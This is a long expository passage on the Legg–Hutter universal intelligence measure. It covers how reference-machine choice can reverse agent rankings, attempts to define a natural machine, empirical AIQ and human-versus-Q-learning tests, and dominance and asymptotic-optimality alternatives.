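The new machine is universal because it can run every program of the ordinary machine with ten extra bits. The environment μ has a program of length 1, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs the ten zeros, which divide its old weight by at least 1,024. The old weights added up to at most 1, so the other environments now have a total weight of at most 1/1,024. Adding more zeros makes this total arbitrarily small.

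Now let μ be chess, and suppose Deep Blue scores 0.9 there and the basic learner 0.1. On the new machine Deep Blue gets at least 0.45 and the learner at most about 0.051, which reverses the order that Legg and Hutter found natural. Even AIXI can score lower than a rival if early rewards carry most of the weight and the machine favours an environment that Hibbard describes. That environment contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps, and uses it to give AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps and the rival a reward of 1. This doesn't contradict AIXI's first place, because the evaluator's machine is no longer the one that defines AIXI's beliefs.

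### Bad beliefs and bad measures

Leike and Hutter (2015) took this further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the main criticism of the measure Hutter helped create. They distinguish the machine that supplies AIXI's initial beliefs, or prior, from the machine that supplies the evaluator's weights, and show that a bad choice of either can be disastrous. Their scores run from 0 to 1, with later rewards discounted. Most of their proofs rely on the fact that a universal weighting remains universal when extra weight is added to one computable environment. Every environment keeps some weight, so the formal definition gives no grounds for rejecting the new weighting.

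Their first example is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose there are two possible actions. On the new machine, every program begins with m bits that state at which steps to swap the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All patterns of swaps have equal weight. If one environment rewards "left" at the first step, for instance, an otherwise identical environment with the same weight rewards "right". Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, so all policies have the same expected reward. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. For an evaluator who uses this machine, all policies tie, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, even though the weights are based on program length.

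Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. They also built it for a specific agent lifetime, and the proof no longer applies if the agent lives longer and the machine is unchanged.

The dogmatic prior does not have that limit. It can be built around any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. The prior includes an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero "hell". If the punishing environment has 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture (ε = 0.01), the agent is about 99% confident that departing from the policy leads to hell. Departing is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum in the ordinary mixture. AIXI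 therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

Experience doesn't correct the belief, because while AIXI obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, and their relative probabilities don't change. AIXI could tell them apart only by disobeying, which it considers too dangerous to try. In a casino with several slot machines, it could stay forever at the first one that pays anything. If the policy it obeys predicts binary digits and gets one in three right, so does AIXI, which is worse than random guessing. The threat doesn't work on a version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, and that version predicts well.

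Three corollaries apply these constructions to the measure. Corollary 13 keeps the evaluator's reference machine fixed and changes AIXI's. Whichever machine the evaluator uses, some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is the score of an agent that minimizes reward. A computable policy can come close to that minimum by storing this agent's first actions in a table, because discounting gives later steps almost no weight. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the table.

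Corollary 14 keeps AIXI as it is and changes the measure. Work out which action AIXI takes first. Construct an environment in which this action leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. Then give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary mixture the remaining 0.01. AIXI's score is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its ordinary score) ≤ 0.01,

while a rival that starts with any other action gets

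0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (its ordinary score) ≥ 0.99.

The rival doesn't need to do anything else for the rest of the test. No agent can score between these values, because the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

Corollary 15 states that any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal weighting. The proof uses the dogmatic weighting again, this time as the measure. Suppose doing nothing earns 0.3 under ordinary weights and a good learner earns 0.8. Under dogmatic weights with ε = 0.01, doing nothing still earns 0.3, but the learner earns about 0.008 if it departs from that policy at its first step. The idle agent now ranks first because the new weights lower its competitors' scores.

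Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments. So if two agents do not score the same in every environment, each outscores the other in at least one, and Hibbard's construction gives one machine that ranks the first agent higher and another that ranks the second higher. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which uses universal machines in a different kind of theory, counts only predictions that hold for every choice of machine. If evaluators adopted that rule, they could not rank any agent above another.

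An agent can protect itself against a bad prior by exploring more. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, a variant whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally poor. Exploration also doesn't remove the bias in the evaluator's weights.

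### The search for a natural machine

The constructions above are obviously contrived, but ruling out such machines requires a definition of "contrived" that does not itself depend on an arbitrary machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find such a definition.

He starts with a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits to print it. A second machine prints the string when it reads "0", and when it reads "1" it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. Both machines are universal, but the string's weight is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the first and more than 1/2 on the second. The one visible difference between the machines is that the second needs only one extra bit to imitate the first, while the first needs about a million to imitate the second.

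Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. A universal machine fed random bits will start to behave like another machine, then another, and so on. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, the shares would measure how natural the machines are, and nobody would have to choose a reference machine. He proved that no such stable distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. Some machines form an endless chain in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises towards 1. A walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever.

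Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares. But if we relabel the outputs of all the machines in such a set by a fixed rule, we get another set with an equally good claim to be the natural one. Müller compares this to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that no similar approach can completely remove the dependence on the machine. His theorems cover only his own approach, but the argument also applies to any criterion that depends only on how machines imitate each other, because such a criterion gives the same result for the relabelled machines as for the originals.

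Others tested experimentally whether small machines agree. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) proposes to call a model of computation natural if it orders strings in nearly the same way as the combined output of many small machines. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) reports that the frequencies of strings produced by five-state Turing machines correlate strongly with those from four-state machines, and that the four-state results agree with the three-state ones. This gives some support to Legg and Hutter's expectation that simple machines roughly agree. However, the experiments used short strings from closely related machines, not environments that respond to an agent, and even strongly correlated measures can rank two close competitors differently.

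Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves for sequence prediction that any such average gives the same weighting as some single universal machine.

Evaluators could also agree on a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a "Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because they expect others to do so, and hold that the exact choice then matters little for their results on learning. For rankings, agreeing in advance would stop an evaluator from picking a machine after seeing the agents, but it would not show that the agreed machine is neutral between them.

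### Short interpreters and symmetric weights

A more precise proposal is to accept a machine only if it and the reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter calculated the interpreter lengths for their bad examples. To run ordinary programs, the indifference machine needs m extra bits, so a limit on length would exclude it for any long-lived agent. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine has to store a description of the dogmatic policy, which may be very long.

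Requiring short interpreters in both directions therefore excludes dogmas about complicated policies, but it is much less effective against dogmas about simple policies. "Do nothing" has a very short description, and describing the heaven-and-hell environment takes little more than specifying AIXI's first action. Only a very tight limit on interpreter length would exclude these cases.

Even a limit of 7 bits would let each weight rise or fall by a factor of up to 128. Suppose agent A does better in some environments and agent B in the others, and we add up each agent's weighted leads. A change of machine could shrink all of A's leads and enlarge all of B's by that factor, so A is certain to stay ahead overall only if its total is more than 128 × 128 = 16,384 times B's. The limit also has to be defined relative to some reference machine, so, as Leike and Hutter point out, the problem of choosing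 one remains.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes a different restriction. It allows rewards from −1 to 1 and gives every environment a mirror image that swaps rewards and punishments. The reference machine must be symmetric, meaning that it assigns the same complexity to an environment and its mirror image. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. Its total score is 0, which means that an agent that does nothing can never beat one with a positive score. The heaven-and-hell trick also fails, because the mirror image rewards whichever first action the original punishes.

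Requiring symmetry leaves open which subjects a test should favour. Alexander and Hutter show how to make any universal machine symmetric by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed, provided that the encoding of histories meets a technical condition. Applied to the machine that gave chess half the weight, this method gives a quarter each to chess and reversed chess, in which losing is rewarded. Deep Blue plays to win in both, so it scores near 0. But a program that learned from its first few games whether winning was rewarded, and then played to win or lose accordingly, would still score very well even if it could only play chess.

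Alexander and Hutter also suggest that sensitivity to the choice of machine could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. An evaluator interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This use of the formula is coherent, but the evaluator could no longer claim that the measure is unbiased. The choice of machine would reflect the evaluator's purpose, much as the bank's share of printed mail did.

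### Hardware, software and environment together

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that choosing a better reference machine would not solve the problem. Let f₁ be a piece of software, f₂ the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether the system has succeeded. Success depends on the whole combination, f₃(f₂(f₁)). Changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure while the software stays the same, so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone has no objective content. Bennett calls the view that software can be judged intelligent on its own computational dualism, because it separates software from hardware as Descartes separated mind from body.

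The objection is sound against anyone who calls AIXI the most intelligent program without naming a machine, but it is less clear that it refutes the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores policies rather than programs. If the same software behaves differently on two computers, it counts as two agents under the measure. The reference machine in the formula determines the weight given to each environment and is separate from the agent's hardware, so an evaluator who described that hardware perfectly would still need the weights.

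Bennett's alternative is to describe software, hardware and environment as one system. He had set out the mathematics in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). Each system has a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false of it, which he calls an abstraction layer. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. Of the policies that fit the examples seen so far, he recommends the "weakest", which rules out the fewest possible outputs, over the one with the shortest description. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this rule generalised 110% to 500% better than choosing the shortest.

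However, Bennett's proof that the rule is optimal gives equal weight to every task that the vocabulary can express. He argues that any other distribution would imply an environment that favors some goals over others. The no-free-lunch theorems use the same even weighting, and the same difficulty arises about what to weight evenly, because a different vocabulary yields a different set of tasks. For a single physical system, Bennett can say that the hardware fixes the vocabulary. But two agents with different hardware would have different vocabularies, and an evaluator would have to choose a common one to compare them.

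Bennett also gives a definition that needs no weights. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B does, plus others. This works when one system can do everything the other can, but it can't rank the two mail sorters if the tasks are to get at least 80% of printed letters right and to get at least 40% of handwritten ones right, because A completes only the first task and B only the second.

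## Universal intelligence tests that were actually run

The proofs about reference machines concern what can go wrong with a badly chosen machine, but an ordinary one picked in good faith might still give a sensible ranking. Two groups tried this in 2011. Shane Legg and Joel Veness tested six artificial agents, using random programs as the environments. A team based mainly in Valencia gave 20 people the same puzzles as a simple learning program.

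### Random programs as environments

Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter measure directly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate programs from random bits, so a program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). Short programs therefore appear more often, and a plain average over the sample already favours simple environments:

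Estimate(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of sampled programs, and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π earns in one trial with the i-th program. The weights differ slightly from the original ones because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest. Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

They wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a row of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. In each round, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first number it writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. For example, if a program reads the action and writes it back as the reward, the same action always earns the highest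 reward.

Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that lacked a read or a write instruction, or that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Alexander and Hutter later built the same symmetry into their version of the measure.

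Legg and Hutter had capped each environment's total reward, but there is no practical way to check whether a random program will stay under such a cap. Legg and Veness instead used trials of a fixed length, which someone had to choose, and counted every round equally. They did not discount later rewards because an agent has usually learned the most by the later rounds.

### A lead that depends on the length of the trial

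The simplest agent, Random, picks its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action, ignores its observations, and usually repeats the best action. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) use Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Q(λ) generalises Q(0), and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. The last agent, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. Legg and Veness tuned the learning agents. They tested every agent on 10,000 programs except MC-AIXI, which is slow to run.

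In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest score to highest, they were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's complex model seemed to learn slowly but to be the most powerful in the end. Attempts to modify it to also do well in short trials failed.

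So the length of the trial determines whether MC-AIXI ranks above Q-learning, just as it determined whether the quick agent ranked above the explorer in Legg and Hutter's example. A buyer who needs an agent for 100,000 rounds has a reason to choose that length, but the designers of a general intelligence test would need some other reason to choose one.

Changes to the machine had less effect. Legg and Veness varied the number of tape symbols from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computing time. The results stayed much the same, although larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning. Discounting gave results like those of shorter trials, in which MC-AIXI had lost its lead. The results are therefore more clearly robust for the simple agents than for the top of the ranking.

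All these machines were also closely related to BF. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They tested neither, and describe their result as a single data point. The result is evidence against the worry that any ordinary machine would give absurd rankings, but it can't show that different ordinary machines would give similar ones.

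Vadinský repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The scores of Freq and the Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those of MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of possible actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considered the test reliable overall, but dependent on its machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, which suggested that the environments might not be complex enough. In a review, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test.

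*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) also found that trial length affected scores. It compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed greatly after short training. One of the neural methods, proximal policy optimisation, learned faster than the other, though both initially scored lower than Q-learning.

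### People and a simple program take the same test

AIQ compared only artificial agents. The anYnt project, described on its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, aimed to measure apes, humans and machines with one test, based on a design Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published in 2010. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version and gave it to people and a Q-learning agent in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011).

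Each environment is a small network of cells. The player moves between cells or stays put, while two characters called Good and Evil repeat a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, and the player has to work out which character is which. Random play earns zero on average. The design rules out traps in which the player's rewards no longer depend on its actions, including the heaven-and-hell environments of Leike and Hutter.

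The 20 participants were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. Each completed seven exercises totaling 350 moves, from one with three cells and 20 moves to one with nine cells and 80 moves. Q-learning took the same 20 tests. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506).

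Q-learning and people both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. The researchers measured this complexity by compressing the sequence of moves, and its correlation with reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. So the test results partly reflected difficulty for both, even though they didn't separate the two.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as their participants. They mainly suspected the distribution of environments. Favouring simple environments fills a test with short, repetitive patterns and leaves little room for accumulated knowledge or rich interaction with others. Legg and Veness offered a similar explanation, that algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns.

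This argument uses the expected ranking to judge the weights. Legg and Veness did much the same when they took the expected order of their agents as a good sign. Checking a new instrument on familiar cases is reasonable, and there is plenty of other evidence that people can do things that Q-learning can't. But if researchers revise a test until people beat Q-learning, the test adds no independent evidence that people are more intelligent. Ranking familiar agents as expected also doesn't make the test neutral between two unfamiliar ones.

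### Choices that helped one side

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried to make the interface fair. People saw coloured squares and abstract symbols, with nothing like a skull and crossbones that would identify Evil. Q-learning received a description of the cells' contents. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, show the same exercise as a string of characters and as a picture. They expect people to score much better with the picture, although both formats contain the same information. They propose that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. They acknowledge that this isn't quite enough, because converting one format into another takes effort, and the effort differs between agents.

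Q-learning also received its rewards as numbers, while people saw an upward arrow in a green circle, a small square in a grey circle or a downward arrow in a red circle. Q-learning is built to maximise those numbers, but a person first has to read the instructions and adopt the goal of collecting green arrows. The designers kept the symbols easy to read because making people work to interpret them would have favoured the program.

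Preparation favoured Q-learning much more clearly. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best. That is four billion steps of practice on environments of the same general kind, whereas the human participants received written instructions. But people could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next, while the program started each one afresh.

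The short exercises probably held Q-learning back. The researchers kept them short because they expected a person to need about four seconds per move and wanted the test to last around 20 minutes. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) let Q-learning run for 10,000 steps. In one eight-cell environment, its average reward slowly approached 0.625. It overtook a simple agent that moves to Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell, which scored about 0.5, but stayed below an agent that could foresee Good's next move, which scored about 0.83. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought longer exercises might increase Q-learning's advantage over people.

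Speed had no effect on the score because everyone got 350 moves. A 20-minute limit would have given the program far more attempts than a person, an advantage that counting moves hides. It would also have penalised anyone who responds slowly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow communication would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test.

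The exercises also gave the player no one to persuade, cooperate with or outwit, because Good and Evil followed fixed routes whatever the player did. They therefore didn't test these abilities, which people use constantly and ordinary Q-learning lacks.

### Repairs and what they cost

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe originally designed an "anytime" test. An examiner can stop it at any point, and the score becomes more accurate the longer it runs. The test starts with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to the agent's performance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that the score reflects how far an agent gets in complexity and speed, rather than its average over all environments. The 2011 prototype did not adjust to the agent's performance.

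An adaptive test spends less time on exercises that are far too easy or too hard, and it gives slow and fast agents a pace that suits them. But the examiner then has to decide how much extra complexity makes up for a slower pace. A different decision could reverse the ranking of an agent that solves hard problems slowly and one that solves easier problems quickly.

Members of the project proposed the Darwin–Wallace distribution in 2011 to address the lack of other agents. Inspired by evolution, it favours environments in which the agent under test has to deal with other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) used the idea in experiments on competition and cooperation in *On Measuring Social Intelligence*. They noted that the earlier tests could apparently distinguish agents of the same kind, but did not place humans and machines on a correct scale.

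Adding other agents makes the tests more like the situations people live in. But the evaluator then has to choose those agents instead of the environments, and that choice can also change the rankings. For example, an agent that is good at exploiting predictable opponents but poor at cooperating will rank high among simple programs that repeat their moves, and lower in a group that shares rewards only with cooperative members.

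A third repair changes what counts as a difficult problem. Hernández-Orallo (2014) objects in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that the Legg–Hutter weights depend on the complexity of the environment, whereas difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution. A maze with thousands of irregular passages takes a long program to describe, but it is easy if always turning left leads to the exit.

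The idea comes from the C-test, a set of letter puzzles that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. One puzzle is to continue the sequence a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. In such puzzles, the program that generates the sequence is also the solution, so the puzzle and its solution have the same complexity. For interactive tasks, Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable score. An agent's total is the sum of its success rates at each level of difficulty.

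With this definition, harder levels don't need ever smaller weights. Suppose an agent's program is 80 bits long. Any task it solves has an acceptable policy of 80 bits, so the task's difficulty is at most 80. The agent therefore fails every task above 80, and its total score is finite even if all levels count equally.

But under this definition, if a 1,000-bit learning program can master a game within the test, the game's difficulty is at most 1,000 bits, however elaborate the strategy the program discovers. Hernández-Orallo also considers adding the logarithm of the computing time to the program's length, so that games requiring long computation would count as harder. The total may then be infinite unless the evaluator limits the computing time or brings back weights for the levels.

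He acknowledges that the choice of tasks within each level still depends on the reference machine. Two agents may also have equal totals when one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, and which is preferable depends on the evaluator's interests. The calculations also take a lot of computing power. Legg and Veness point out that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers can do this work in advance, and that this is better than giving every agent thousands of useless tasks.

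### Recent tests in this tradition

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different approach. Pereyda and Holder object that random programs are rarely complex and needn't resemble real problems, so they start from existing tests and measure how complex the tests are and how similar they are to each other. Five near-copies of one task would therefore not count as five separate tasks.

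To measure a task's complexity, they train many neural networks of different sizes on it and record the smallest network that reaches each level of performance. The complexity is the area under the resulting curve. To measure how dissimilar two tasks are, they train a network on mixtures of the two and compare its results with a straight line between its results on each task alone. The further the results on the mixtures deviate from the line, the more dissimilar the tasks are.

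The measures gave plausible results on small examples. Recognising 100 kinds of object in photographs had the highest measured complexity, and balancing a pole on a cart had the lowest. Copying the set of handwritten digits several times did not change its complexity. The dissimilarity was 0.00017 between the digits and themselves, and 0.018 between the digits and a set of photographs.

Pereyda and Holder use these measurements to place each test as a point in a space, with more complex tests further from the origin. They multiply each point's distance from the origin by the agent's result on that test. The agent's score is the volume of the shape formed by its points and the origin. This method changes how the results combine, though it may sound like only a way of discovering the right weights.

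If print and handwriting are the only tests, each of the two mail sorters has a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of its two results. A gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B ranks first, whereas a plain average put A first. The measured complexity and dissimilarity don't affect the triangle ranking, because they scale both areas by the same factor. The method eliminates the dispute about w in this case, but only because multiplying the results favours balanced agents.

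The measurements also depend on the networks that produce them. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that a different pool of agents could change the distances between tests, and that finding a measure independent of agents is still an open problem. They converted the pole-balancing task into image classification so that the same kind of network could handle all the tasks. In this framework, a reference population of agents takes over much of the reference machine's role.

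*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead uses a language model as the reference machine. In its new C-test, an agent has to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise. A program is now a hint written in ordinary language. The less probable the hint is under the model, given the sequence, the longer it is in bits, so an obvious hint is short. An item's difficulty is the length of the best hint found plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needs to produce the continuation.

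Hernández-Orallo's procedure generated 151 items and checked that each had a stable answer and no equally simple alternative. With the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 items passed every stage. Among the 12 language models that took the test, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For ten of them, ability correlated at 0.76 with a general index from the research group Epoch AI. These are good results for a small reference model, which can be used to generate problems for much stronger models.

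They are less informative about neutrality between designs, because every agent was a language model and so was the reference machine. Something that one language model assigns a low probability may be difficult for others for the same reason. Hernández-Orallo openly accepts a bias towards English and Western culture, and gives the inclusion of human knowledge as a reason for using a language model as the reference machine. He contrasts this with SuperARC, a 2026 test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that mostly uses sequences of 0s and 1s to keep cultural knowledge out.

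In his results, the ranking of agents also changed with the reference model. Agents can be ranked by the difficulty at which their estimated success rate falls to one third. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94. With Phi-4-reasoning, the order reversed, with Haiku at 97 bits and Flash-Lite at 125. Only 38 items qualified under Phi-4-reasoning, so the reversal may partly reflect a different and smaller sample. However, the choice of reference model also determines which items enter the test.

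## Ranking agents without weighting the environments

All the tests described so far combine scores across environments, so somebody had to decide how much each environment counts. An evaluator can avoid weighting the environments by asking whether one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, whether an agent eventually does as well as possible in every environment, or which agent wins more often. But these comparisons either leave most agents unranked or require some other choice in place of the weights.

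### Doing at least as well everywhere

One agent dominates another if it scores at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No weights can then put the dominated agent ahead. In a narrow class of environments, dominance can settle a comparison. The learner and the contrarian from the section on no-free-lunch theorems both start with left. The learner then repeats left after a reward of 1 and switches to right after a 0, and the contrarian does the opposite. If left and right each have a fixed reward of 0 or 1, the two-step totals are:

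| Rewards for left, right | Learner | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner dominates the contrarian across the first four environments. If we add a fifth that pays 1 for left on the first step and 1 for right on the second, the contrarian gets 2 there and the learner gets 1, so neither dominates the other.

Leike and Hutter prove that a spoiler of this kind exists for every pair of policies. Policy Y can dominate policy X only if the two behave differently somewhere. If they do, there is a first history that both can reach and after which they choose different actions. The spoiler environment replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes X's action and 0 for ever otherwise. X outscores Y there, so Y does not dominate X. A program for this environment only has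 to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if X is not.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Because of them, no policy dominates any other in the class of all computable environments, so a policy that does nothing is undominated, just as AIXI is. An evaluator who considers the buddy environments contrived could not remove them by banning exotic programs, because finite-state machines are enough to build them. A more selective ban would need a justification, just as giving them a weight of zero would.

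On a finite list of tasks, one agent may well dominate another, and ranking agents by dominance is the safest way to rank them. But it leaves the two mail sorters unranked, because each does better on one kind of mail.

### Succeeding in the long run

Belot could rank some predictors without weights because his standard of eventual success allows any finite number of mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) applies a similar standard to agents that act. At each step, it measures the gap between the agent's expected discounted future reward and the highest that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows serious mistakes to continue forever as long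 as they become rare.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount. Suppose going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. At a discount of 0.95 per step, six downs in a row reduce the agent's future reward by about a quarter, so an agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making such runs. Say it makes none after step 1,000. A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on six downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never discovers this and keeps earning at most 1/2, while always going down would be worth about 0.74.

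This proof relies on there being a step after which the agent never makes another run of six, and an agent that randomises may have no such step. If it starts a run with probability 1/t at step t, it will start about seven between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, and infinitely many overall, although the share of its time they take up shrinks towards zero. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) construct a randomising agent that meets the strong standard. It explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Their proof covers all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent does not keep becoming more far-sighted. The impossibility result therefore applies only to deterministic agents.

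The choice of reference machine does not affect whether this agent succeeds or whether BayesExp meets the weak standard. The machine determines only an agent's initial beliefs. An agent that never stops experimenting eventually gathers enough evidence to correct those beliefs, unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

The standard has other problems as a way of ranking real agents. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic program can meet even the weak version, because another program can simulate the agent and give a reward of 1 only for actions the agent does not take. The standard therefore cannot rank deterministic programs against one another, since they all fail it. If the discount makes an agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, there may be no policy at all that meets the weak version.

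The standard also favours recklessness. Suppose two environments differ only in what a button does. An agent earns 0.9 at every step until it presses the button, which cuts its reward to 0 for ever in the first environment and raises it to 1 for ever in the second. An agent that never presses the button fails, because it falls short by 0.1 at every step in the second environment. An agent that presses it immediately passes in both, because the standard compares its reward only with the best still possible, which after the press is 0 in the first environment. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and they regard this as unavoidable for learning agents in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

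In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward for ever. A strongly optimal agent must then try every computable plan infinitely often, provided that the occasion for it keeps recurring. If it gave up on a plan after ten tries, it would fail in an environment that looks the same so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh. Some plans are dangerous, and if one has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. With probability 1, the agent eventually ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has no further opportunity to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

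AIXI fails the weak standard because it sometimes stops experimenting, and Cohen and colleagues think this can be reasonable. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the date will never come, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the second action and gives up a small chance of getting twice the reward forever.

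They propose a more modest guarantee, that an agent which leaves its experiments to a mentor will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. An evaluator who adopted this standard would have to choose a mentor instead of weights for the environments.

### Treating environments as voters

A third approach counts each environment as one vote for whichever agent scores higher in it. With three agents and three tasks, the votes can go round in a circle:

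| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Agent Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agent R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

P beats Q on tasks 1 and 3, Q beats R on tasks 1 and 2, and R beats P on tasks 2 and 3. Each of these wins is by two votes to one, so majority voting produces a cycle and gives no ranking. Cycles also occur in games between real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* analysed results in which a version of the Go program AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won essentially all its games against another program, Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version.

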